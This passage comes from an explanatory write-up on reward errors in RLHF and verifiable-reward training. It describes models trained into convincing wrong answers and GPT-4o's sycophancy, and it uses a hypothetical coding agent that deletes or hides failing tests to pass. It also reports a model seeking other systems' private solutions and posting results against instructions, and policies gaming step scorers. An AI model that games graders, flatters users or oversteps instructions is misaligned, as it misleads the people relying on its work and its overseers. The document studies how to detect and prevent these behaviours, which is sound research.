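Shared misconceptions are the extreme case. Suppose every labeller is wrong about the same 5% of comparisons, and each makes independent errors on 5.3% of the others. Each labeller is still wrong 10% of the time, but a majority of three is wrong on 5.8% of comparisons, and a majority of a thousand would still be wrong on 5%. Agreement between two labellers is 91%, up from 82% when all errors are independent, so the labels look more reliable. Adjudication doesn't help much, because the two labellers agree on a wrong answer in 5.3% of cases. The raters who watched the robot gripper from a single camera angle had this problem.

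One set of measurements suggests that people share many of their mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had student programmers judge whether programs were correct. The students' verdicts correlated with actual correctness at 0.49. If their errors had been independent, two students' verdicts would have correlated with each other at about 0.49², or 0.24, but they correlated at 0.63. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a benchmark's tests. Some of those tests may be faulty, so some of the students' apparent shared mistakes may have been correct verdicts.

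### Looking for errors in existing preference data

A developer can check a finished dataset by training a reward model on it and looking at the labels that differ from the model's predictions. *RLTHF* (2025), a study of how to direct human effort to the hardest comparisons, did this with two public datasets. The reward model's predictions differed from 25% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants, and from 20% of those in TL;DR, a collection of Reddit summaries. After the researchers flipped all of these labels, models trained on the data improved more than models trained on the original labels.

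The researchers conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. If so, over half of the contradicted labels were wrong, which is more than 12.5% of all labels in HH-RLHF and more than 10% in TL;DR. The evidence is indirect because flipping also makes the labels more consistent, and a model may learn better from consistent labels whether or not they are right.

An earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024), found that a public reward model contradicted 26% of the dataset's 160,800 labels, even though it had trained on them. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo label each response as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73% of pairs, these labels favoured neither response, and when the researchers read pairs themselves, they often could not tell the responses apart. Many of the contradicted labels may therefore be nearly arbitrary choices rather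 than mistakes. Where GPT-4 Turbo's labels did favour one response, they tended to agree with the reward model rather than the human label. That could mean the human was wrong, or that the two models have similar biases.

A direct check can find much higher error rates, as Zhu and Kang's did for the BIRD database queries. Unlike a query, however, a preference may not have a right answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels record a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on how the question is put, and some no preference at all. It adds that the field does not yet have tools to distinguish these cases. A majority vote among three people does not show that any of them has a real preference, because they would produce a majority even if none of them did.

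The records kept with each label limit what anyone can find out later. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesizes that labels shift with the rater's state, but notes that the available datasets typically contain only the prompt, the responses and the choice. If developers also record who gave each label, when, and how long it took, they can at least look for fatigue and drift.

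### Rare actions in preference data

A reward model learns little about an action that rarely appears in its training data, even if the labels are accurate. Suppose a model takes some unwanted action in 1 response in 10,000, and labellers compare 100,000 pairs of responses. The action would appear about 20 times in those 200,000 responses. At the same rate, it would appear about 32 times in HH-RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons of four continuations each for their story task, and the action would appear about twice in that data.

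Labellers will miss some of the 20 tricks, and a response with an unnoticed trick may well win its comparison, because tricks make work look better than it is. Suppose such a response wins 75% of the time, and a response with a noticed trick always loses. If labellers notice 12 of the 20, the responses with tricks lose 14 comparisons and win 6, so the labels still penalise the trick, but weakly. If labellers notice only a third, these responses win half their comparisons and the reward model gets no signal against the trick, and if they notice fewer than a third, the labels reward it.

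Testing the reward model in the usual way would not reveal the problem. A test set of 2,000 further comparisons has a 67% chance of containing no examples of the action. Even if the reward model gets every example wrong, its accuracy over all comparisons falls by about 0.02 percentage points.

Labelling new responses during training helps somewhat, because the unwanted action becomes more common as training reinforces it. If it reaches 1% of responses, 1,000 new pairs will contain about 20 examples, as many as the original 100,000 did. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels this way for summaries and retrained the reward model 19 times in each run. They found it hard to keep label quality high, because the reward model might already have trained on a poor labeller's answers by the time they identified that person. They recommended collecting labels in batches, which leaves time to check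 each batch before using it.

### Convincing wrong answers

Common mistakes can be just as hard to correct if they are all biased in the same direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists a preference for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the usual faults of preference data. It recommends fact-checking and expert labels for fluent but wrong answers. For example, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the only way to tell an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced is to check, and preference labelling usually skips that step because it is expensive.

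Wen and colleagues tested whether training makes such errors worse. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The answer key came from people who worked without a time limit. The researchers trained the model with a reward model based on either judgments of similar arguments or general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests, which imitated the way people check code.

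No humans graded the models during training. Afterwards, 35 people judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing which outputs came from the trained models. They had three minutes per answer, with access to the passage, and ten minutes per program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
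|---|---|---|
| questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was barely more accurate. When the models were trained with the task-specific reward model, people's verdicts were less accurate than chance. A majority vote would not have helped, because if a wrong answer has a 65% chance of convincing each labeller, it has a 72% chance of convincing at least two of three.

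The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first one. On the reading task, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Most people can't read 3,700 words in three minutes, let alone check an argument against them.

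However, these results may not show what ordinary training does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each story so short that GPT-4o judged about 87% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model did not see the story. Neither model could therefore learn what was true, so persuasion was the main way to earn reward. When they reran training, the language model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

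They then repeated the version with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, gave both models the full story and made a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. However, it did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also depend on the older model.

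The replication covered one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task. The critics' post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team, which says that popular training software often truncates text and that the team deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article.

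The dispute is about what caused the convincing wrong answers, so it doesn't affect the measurements of how accurately people judged them. The judges had the full passage and a financial incentive to be right, yet they accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. If a developer used labels like these as rewards, training would reward many convincing errors.

### User ratings as a reward

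Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from a product's users, rather than from paid labellers, has already produced misleading behaviour in practice. Users get no labelling instructions or hidden test items, and they often rate answers about themselves.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

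The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. According to OpenAI's early assessment, however, the new reward and other changes, including to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI's account does not separate their effect from that of the other changes.

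Even a huge number of raters does not protect against a bias that many of them share. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and it blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

The tests before release had a similar flaw. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, and its measures for such trials include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results of the trial and the automated evaluations were good, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to give more weight to such impressions, add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release.

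### Correct labels applied backwards

Training can also reinforce the wrong behaviour when the labels are right. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write happy continuations of stories, a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward, so the continuations that labellers liked least received the highest reward.

The bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. Flipping the reward alone would usually lead to gibberish, which is easy to spot. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening of the story. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

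Agreement statistics and hidden items would not have caught this bug, because the labellers had done their work correctly. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller halt a run, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can by pulling a cord. A developer can also catch the fault before training starts by running about twenty pairs, each with one obviously better response, through the complete training code and checking that the better response gets the higher reward. The check should use the reward that enters the update, because a later line of code can reverse the sign even when the reward model scores every pair correctly.

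## Grading individual steps as well as results

An accurate reward that enters the update with the right sign can still encourage a wrong step, because it applies to the whole rollout. If a model genuinely repairs the code but deletes a slow test along the way, the reward for the repair can also reinforce the deletion. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who asked how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

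### When accidental credit cancels out

Suppose a quarter of the rollouts on every task succeed. GRPO then gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If deleting a slow test has nothing to do with repairing the bug, a quarter of the deletions occur in successful rollouts and the rest in failed ones, so their average advantage is

0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58 = 0

The blame in failed rollouts cancels the credit in successful ones unless the deletion helps the score, even slightly. For example, deleting a slow test might let the agent finish within its time limit a little more often.

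| Deletion | Rollouts with it that score 1 | Average advantage | Total over 160 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated to success | 25% | 0 | 0 ± 13 |
| saves a little time | 30% | +0.12 | +18 ± 13 |
| removes the failing test | 100% | +1.73 | +277 |

The ± figures are one standard deviation, the typical effect of luck. Over 1,600 deletions, the time-saving kind would total about +185 ± 42. More data therefore removes accidental credit, but it makes training more certain to reinforce a deletion that really raises the score.

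With few samples, whether training reinforces an unwanted action depends on luck. If only four rollouts contain an unrelated deletion, there is a 26% chance that at least two of them also fix the bug, and training would then make such deletions more likely overall.

The baseline matters too. Suppose the agent tidies up only after it has repaired the bug, and deletes a slow test in 1 of every 1,000 tidy-ups. A fair baseline would then be 1, because success is already certain, so no choice would earn any credit. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so whatever the agent does while tidying gets a credit of +1.73. On average this still cancels, because encouraging the 999 rollouts that leave the test alone lowers the deletion's log-odds by as much as encouraging the one deletion raises them. But since all the upward push comes from that one rollout, the effects may not cancel in a given run.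 A run with 500 tidy-ups has a 39% chance of containing at least one deletion, and if it does, the net effect is to make deletion more likely.

### The origins of step grading

One remedy is to score the steps separately. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared this with grading only the result, using school-level mathematics. People marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Both kinds of feedback led to similar final accuracy. Among right answers, however, 12.4% contained a wrong step when the model had learned from final answers alone, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with step feedback. Much of that gap may exist because the second model had also imitated human-written solutions, since another model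 that imitated them and then learned from final answers had a rate of 3.7%.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems and used them to train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct. When this model picked one solution from many for each of 500 test problems, it chose correctly 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on results. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the step labels were wrong. More importantly for training, Lightman and colleagues used the reward model's scores only to choose among finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions never learned from those scores, so it had no opportunity to exploit their errors.

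### Step scores for an agent

Lambert notes that step labels record whether a step is correct, not whether the model is on the right path. For agents, even correctness is hard to judge, because an action such as deleting a file can be right in one project and wrong in another. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that developers therefore have to estimate the value of an agent's action from how the rollout ends.

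That estimate fails for the coding agent. Rollouts in which it deletes the failing test always pass, so the deletion would get one of the highest step scores. PRIME, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes as deriving step scores from outcome labels alone, has the same problem. Such scores remove the need to label steps, but they keep the original grader's false positives and credit them more precisely to the steps that caused them. To give the deletion a low score, the developer needs step labels from a person or a separate judge that recognizes it as wrong.

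Even a correct step score may be too weak. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, combine the two signals like this:

advantage of a step = advantage of the result + λ × advantage of the step score

They set λ to 0.5 and standardize each step score against the same turn in the other rollouts. Suppose the deletion gets a low step score and the other 15 rollouts in the group all get the same higher score. The deletion's step advantage is then −3.87, the lowest possible, which λ halves to −1.94. If four rollouts pass, including the one with the deletion, the deletion's combined advantage is 1.73 − 1.94 = −0.2, so training barely discourages it. If only the rollout with the deletion passes, the sum is 3.87 − 1.94 = +1.9, and training still encourages the deletion. Any variation among the other step scores makes the penalty smaller.

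The reasoning before a deletion command has its own score, so training can discourage the command while encouraging the plan that led to it. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) addresses this by crediting each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, so a low score for the command also lowers the credit for the plan.

### How policies game step scores

A policy can learn to exploit a process reward model because the model is a learned grader. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with step scores as the only reward. When Skywork scored the steps, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored them, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to 0%.

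To test what Skywork had rewarded, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain came from wording. The policy had exploited the other scorer by writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which got full marks because it contains no error. An earlier direct search for strings that would raise that scorer's scores had failed, so passing such a test did not make it safe for training. These problems were far too hard for the small model, so it could earn little reward by actually solving them.

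How a developer combines the step scores affects how the policy can exploit them. Cheng and colleagues found that adding the scores made training collapse almost immediately, because the policy learned to write high-scoring introductory thoughts without solving anything. In the coding agent's case, thirty harmless steps worth 0.5 each would outweigh a deletion scored at −5. Cheng and colleagues instead used the lowest step score as the value of the whole solution. Training then took 30% as many steps to match the results of training on checked answers.

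But scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step rewards a policy for doing very little, and Cheng and colleagues also saw solutions shrink to a single step or none. Tiwari and colleagues were already using the lowest score when their policy learned to write its one empty sentence. Averaging the scores can instead reward a policy for adding steps, because each bad step then counts for less. One bad step lowers the average by up to a tenth in a ten-step solution, but by at most a fiftieth in a fifty-step solution. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies rewarded partly for their average step score wrote more and more steps.

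The damage also depends on the model. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced answer checking with the product of the step scores, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 71.1% after ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.0%, compared with 92.3% after ordinary GRPO. Their remedy uses step scores only when every rollout in a group fails, because that group would otherwise provide no training signal under GRPO. The smaller model scored 72.1% with this method.

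This remedy keeps the policy from exploiting the step scorer in groups where rollouts get different results on the answer check, but it would not help with deleted tests. If a rollout passes by deleting tests, its group contains a success, so the training program does not use the step scores that could have penalized the deletion.

Zhao and colleagues observed similar gaming in an agent that uses tools. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit film trailers. One language model scored every turn, and another judged many of the finished edits. At first the step scores improved the agent's use of tools. Later the agent reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls, and its step scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks. By the end, it did worse on three of the four kinds of task than an agent trained only on results.

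Reducing the weight of the step scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50 preserved the early gains. The overall score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on results alone, and most of the benefit came from the longest tasks. A developer could use temporary step scores to teach the coding agent to reproduce a bug before editing anything. But once the scores fade out, they no longer discourage the agent from deleting tests.

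### Penalties for listed actions

Some checks have to stay on throughout training. Verma describes web agents that were rewarded for each step and learned to fill in form fields forever without submitting the form. Rewarding steps only when the agent finished the task left an untrained agent with no reward at all, because it always failed. Verma recommends making rewards for things like efficiency depend on success, but applying safety terms to every rollout.

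For the coding agent, a safety term could subtract 1 from the reward whenever the agent deletes an original test. A veto that sets the reward to 0 is weaker, because a failed rollout already has a reward of 0. Both rules apply whether the deleted test was slow or failing. The penalty needed depends on how often the check detects the deletion, as calculated earlier.

A rule like this takes little compute, needs no labelled steps and doesn't rely on a learned scorer that the agent could fool. But someone must write the list of penalized actions, and the agent can get the same benefit from an action that is not on it, such as emptying a test instead of deleting it. The rule will also penalize honest work on a task that requires removing an obsolete test. Unless the developer applies the penalty only to the offending step, training will have the opposite credit problem and discourage the good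 repair along with the deletion.

Verma advises checking the state of the environment instead of matching the text of commands. A rule that searches for a delete command would miss a script that removes a file another way, and might flag a harmless command that only mentions deletion.

### Checks on the final state

A final-state check examines the project after the rollout for changes the developer doesn't allow. The test-file fingerprints described earlier are one example, and they reveal a deletion however the agent carried it out. A broader check can also confirm that the agent edited only relevant files and left no stray programs running. These checks take little computing time, but someone has to specify the permitted changes for each kind of task.

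A check of the final state misses actions that leave no trace in it. An agent could delete a test, work without it and put it back before finishing. It could also copy a ready-made fix, as Qwen-Turbo did in some rollouts the Qwen Team reviewed, and leave a project that looks like an honest repair. It could send data elsewhere without changing the project. To catch these actions, a grader needs a record of the steps the agent took.

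### Reading the whole rollout

Even with a complete record, judging one step at a time may not be enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work alone for long periods. In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

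In another case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The model instead submitted them on GitHub, as the public benchmark's instructions said to do. The result was a real improvement, so a grader that measured only the improvement would have rewarded the rollout. A reviewer who looked only at the submission could also have missed the violation, because the model was following the benchmark's rules. The violation becomes clear only when the reviewer compares the submission with OpenAI's original instruction.

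The coding agent could do something similar in four steps. It notes that the failing test is slow, moves the slow tests to a separate folder, sets the default test run to skip that folder, and reports that all tests pass. Each step looks like ordinary maintenance, but together they remove the failing test from the check. A reviewer who reads all four steps can catch this, as well as a copied solution that the final-state check would miss.

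OpenAI paused the model and added a monitor that reads the sequence of steps in a session as it unfolds and can stop the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It published no detection rate, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The monitor's first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been reducing its unnecessary interruptions. The monitor was a safeguard for a model in use, and if a developer used one like it to set rewards, every false alarm would withhold a reward from honest work.

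People would need about 27,000 hours to read all 160,000 of the coding agent's rollouts in full, at ten minutes each, so a language model would have to do most of the reading. Language models can miss a lot, though. Gupta and Joshi report testing one on artificial examples of cheating by coding agents. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of cheating caught with the share of alarms that were correct and is 1 for a perfect detector. The model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten rollouts, but stayed between 0 and 0.4 for "semantic" hacks, presumably those that depend on what the code means.

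GRPO already produces 16 rollouts per task, so a developer can compare them without generating more. One rollout that deletes a test stands out against fifteen that leave it alone. The comparison works best while the action is still rare, and is much less useful once most of the group deletes the test.

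## Finding rare rewarded actions during and after training

Developers usually follow a training run by plotting the average reward at each step, but the coding agent's deletions are too rare to show up on that plot. If the agent repairs the bug in 20% of its other attempts, one deletion in every 1,000 rollouts raises the average reward by 0.0008. With 256 rollouts per step, chance alone typically moves a step's average by about 0.025, roughly thirty times as much.

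The average reward rises if deletions spread, but it would also rise if the agent were learning to repair bugs. An average of 0.6 can mean that the agent repairs 60% of bugs, or that it deletes the failing test in half its rollouts and repairs the bug in 20% of the rest. In the second case, it repairs only 10% of bugs overall, half as many as before.

### When wrong work gains on right work

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where rewards come from automatic checks. Let G be the probability that a rollout is correct, and H the probability that it is wrong but the grader accepts it. If the grader accepts all correct rollouts, the average reward is G + H. The hacked share, H/(G + H), is the fraction of accepted rollouts that are wrong. For the coding agent, this share starts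 at 0.5% and reaches 83% when the agent deletes the test in half its rollouts.

A model can do more correct work even as the hacked share of its accepted rollouts grows. If acceptance rises from 30% to 32% while the hacked share rises from 10% to 12%, correct work grows from 27% to 28.2% of all rollouts. If the hacked share rises to 20% instead, correct work falls to 25.6%. Moya and colleagues assume an idealized form of training that always moves the parameters in the direction that raises the reward fastest, so the reward is rising whenever correct work is declining.

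Whether the hacked share grows depends on how the model's parameters link the different kinds of rollout. Let s_G be the direction of adjustment that most increases the log-probability of right work, s_H the same for wrong accepted work, and s_N the same for rejected work. Each is a list of numbers, one per parameter. The hacked share grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + hacked share × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

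The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, which gives a positive number when two directions broadly agree. Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. Leakage is positive if adjustments that favour right work over rejected work also favour wrong accepted work over right work. For the coding agent, that could happen if learning to finish tasks increased its tendency to delete tests more than its tendency to repair code. Leakage would be negative if learning to trace faults helped repairs more than deletions.

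The second term, hack bias, is never negative and increases with the hacked share. At a hacked share of 0.5% it is tiny, so what happens to a rare action depends mostly on leakage. Suppose leakage is −0.3 and |s_H − s_G|² is 1. Deletions then become less common relative to repairs when they make up less than 30% of accepted work, and more common when they make up more than 30%. In a real run both values change as the model learns, so the threshold changes too.

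For the simplest policy, which keeps one score for each kind of rollout, the condition reduces to a comparison of G and H:

rate of change of ln(H/G) = (1 − G − H) × (H − G)

Whichever kind of accepted work is more common grows faster than the other. Repairs outgrow deletions on a task where the agent repairs the bug in 20% of rollouts, but deletions outgrow repairs if it repairs the bug only once in 10,000 rollouts. Moya and colleagues don't claim that neural networks follow this rule in general, but the rule agrees with the earlier evidence that tricks spread more easily on hard tasks.

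They also ran small simulations in which the grader accepted two thirds of responses at the start. When the initial hacked share was 10%, right answers and reward rose together. At 30%, right answers rose and then fell while reward kept rising. At 50%, right answers fell throughout.

### Why the grader's record is not enough

Suppose a developer keeps a complete log of a run, with every task, rollout, reward and parameter. Moya and colleagues compare two possible cases with the same starting model, tasks, grader and random choices. Everything the grader accepts is right in one case, but some of it is wrong in the other.

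The model produces the same first rollout in both cases, and the grader gives it the same reward because the grader's program doesn't depend on whether the work is right. The update is therefore the same, so the next step starts from the same model. The same argument applies to every later step, so the two logs are identical. Any alarm that uses only the log must go off in both cases or in neither. If the alarm involves chance, its probability of detecting wrong work equals its probability of giving a false alarm when there is none.

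Knowing that some accepted work is wrong doesn't help. Any method of labelling accepted rollouts from the log has at least a 50% chance of mislabelling a given rollout in some case consistent with the log. No adjustment to training based on the log, including the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, can be guaranteed to reduce wrong work without also reducing right work, because the log would be the same if the right and wrong rollouts changed places.

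These proofs apply to methods that use no information about the task except the grader's verdicts. But a developer who knows that the coding agent must not delete tests can search its log, which contains every deletion command. That rule has to come from a source other than the grader.

### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues use audits to check whether accepted rollouts are really right. After the grader has scored a batch, the developer audits each accepted rollout with a fixed probability, such as one in four. At that rate, each rollout found to be wrong counts four times, because on average three other wrong rollouts went unaudited. The training program uses these counts to estimate which adjustment would make wrong accepted rollouts more likely, and subtracts it from the ordinary GRPO update.

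That subtraction can also make right work less likely, because both kinds of work depend on the same parameters. The researchers therefore first remove the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate, a step called projection. The acceptance rate is G + H, so a correction that lowers H without changing the sum must raise G by the same amount.

Under the paper's assumptions, the hacked share at time t has an upper limit:

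hacked share ≤ e^(−ct) × initial share + (B/4c) × (1 − e^(−ct))

Here c combines the correction's size with how directly it acts on wrong work, and B is the greatest push towards wrong work from the grader's rewards. The effect of the initial share fades, but under a constant push the limit settles at B/4c. For example, if B is 0.4 and c is 1, the limit settles at 10%, and doubling c halves it.

The researchers tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table, giving a 12-digit answer. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint with the right last two digits but at least one wrong digit before them, so copying the hint earned a reward for a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied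 and rejected answers. Each reinforcement learning run used 320 rollouts, and the results table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Accepted | Right |
|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| ordinary GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| auditing all accepted answers | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| auditing half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| auditing a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| auditing a quarter, no projection | 99.5% | 96.1% |

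Ordinary GRPO looks as successful as any of the corrected runs when judged by reward alone. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. Projection did not improve the final result, but it helped the model learn faster. With full auditing, the model correctly answered 85% of a separate set of problems after five rounds with projection, and 66% without it.

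The guarantees assume exact updates rather than sample estimates, a fixed grader that never rejects correct work, and accurate audits that cover all the incorrect work the grader accepts. The experiment did not meet all of these conditions. Partial audits can still be enough if they move training in roughly the right direction, as they did here. But every accepted rollout needs some chance of being audited, because the estimate omits any kind of incorrect work that the developer never audits.

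The experiment also provides little evidence about rare actions, because 56% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. If only 0.5% had been wrong, as for the coding agent, 72 audits would have had a 70% chance of finding no wrong answers. Auditing fewer rollouts also makes the correction noisier. At one audit per 100 accepted rollouts, each wrong rollout found counts 100 times, so a single case can dominate an update.

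### How many rollouts to read

The simplest audit is to read rollouts at random. If an action has probability p, the chance that n random rollouts contain no example of it is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one case takes about

n = 3/p

rollouts. That is 3,000 for an action that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts, and 30,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000. The rule also works in reverse. A reader who finds no case in 3,000 random rollouts can be 95% confident that the action occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

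Both uses assume that the reader always recognizes the action. If the action occurs in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, a reader who notices four cases out of five needs 3,750 rollouts instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of noticing at least one. A single case can also look like a fluke, and a 95% chance of seeing at least ten takes nearly 16,000 rollouts, even if the reader notices every case.

### Where to look first

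A developer looking for wrongly rewarded actions can skip the rollouts that failed. Of the coding agent's 160,000 rollouts, about 32,000 pass, including all 160 deletions. Skipping failures helps more on hard tasks, where there are few honest repairs among the passing rollouts. Suppose that each task has the same number of rollouts, that the agent repairs the bug only 1% of the time on the hardest tenth of the tasks, and that half of all the deletions happen there. Deletions would then make up about a third of the passing rollouts on those tasks, compared with 0.5% overall.

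| Rollouts to sample from | Number | Share with a deletion | Needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 160,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| all that passed | 32,100 | 0.5% | 600 |
| those that passed on the hardest tenth of tasks | 240 | 33% | 8 |

The last row depends on an invented distribution, but this kind of search is useful even if deletions are only somewhat concentrated on hard tasks. It will miss an action that occurs mainly on easy tasks, such as deleting a slow test after a successful repair.

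Sudden rises in score are another place to look. Suppose the agent passes 3 of 16 attempts at a task on the first pass through the data and 12 of 16 on the next. If its success rate were still 20%, it would pass 12 or more about three times in a million. Something has changed, and reading a few of the new passes should show whether the agent has learned to repair the bug or found a trick. This works only once an action has begun to spread, because a lone deletion looks like a lone lucky repair in the scores. (With enough earlier runs to learn from, a simulator such as SimHack can estimate when the rise will come.)

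Comparing two graders can reveal an unwanted action the first time it is rewarded. The developer runs a second grader on every passing rollout and reads the rollouts it rejects. A second grader that restores the original tests would disagree with the ordinary grader about nearly all of the 160 deletions. Ray's fuzzing made the same comparison before training, using deliberately wrong answers instead of the policy's own. The method fails if both graders make the same mistake, as two judging models might if both accept an answer because it is explained confidently.

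Samples chosen in these ways overstate how common an action is. To estimate the overall rate, the developer can weight each case by the inverse of its chance of being sampled. Suppose the developer reads all 240 passing rollouts on the hardest tasks and a random 1 in 100 of the other passing rollouts. The hard tasks contribute 80 deletions, and each deletion in the random sample counts as 100. On average the random sample contains 0.8 deletions, which adds 80 and gives the correct total of 160. Any one sample will usually contain none, one or two, so the estimate will usually be 80, 180 or 280. Targeted sampling finds examples without much reading, but measuring a rate still takes many random rollouts.

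### Automated screens and false alarms

A language model can read every rollout and flag suspicious ones for a person to check. Suppose it catches 90% of deletions and wrongly flags 1% of the other rollouts. This is generous, because the models that Zhong and colleagues tested missed far more than 10% of the cheating on long coding tasks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| with a deletion | 144 | 16 | 160 |
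| without a deletion | 1,598 | 158,242 | 159,840 |

Only 144 of the 1,742 flags, or 8%, are correct. The screen catches 90% of deletions and wrongly flags only 1% of rollouts without one, but there are 999 such rollouts for every deletion, so most flags are false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.09%.

An easier improvement is to screen only the rollouts that passed. The screen then flags the same 144 deletions and about 320 honest repairs, so 31% of the flags are correct. Adding a second screen that made independent mistakes would raise that to about 97%, but would miss another 14 deletions. However, two language models that read the same text are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

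If the developer sets the reward to 0 for every flagged rollout without checking, about 320 honest repairs lose their reward. If the false alarms are systematic, the agent may learn to avoid legitimate edits to tests.

The unflagged rollouts also need random audits, mainly to find kinds of misconduct that the screen does not detect. Suppose the agent also empties tests instead of deleting them in 1% of its rollouts, and the screen does not check for this. These 1,600 rollouts pass unflagged, and about 60 random audits of unflagged passing rollouts would probably find one. Random audits are less useful for finding the 16 missed deletions, which are scattered among about 31,700 unflagged passing rollouts, because a 95% chance of seeing even one takes nearly 6,000 audits.

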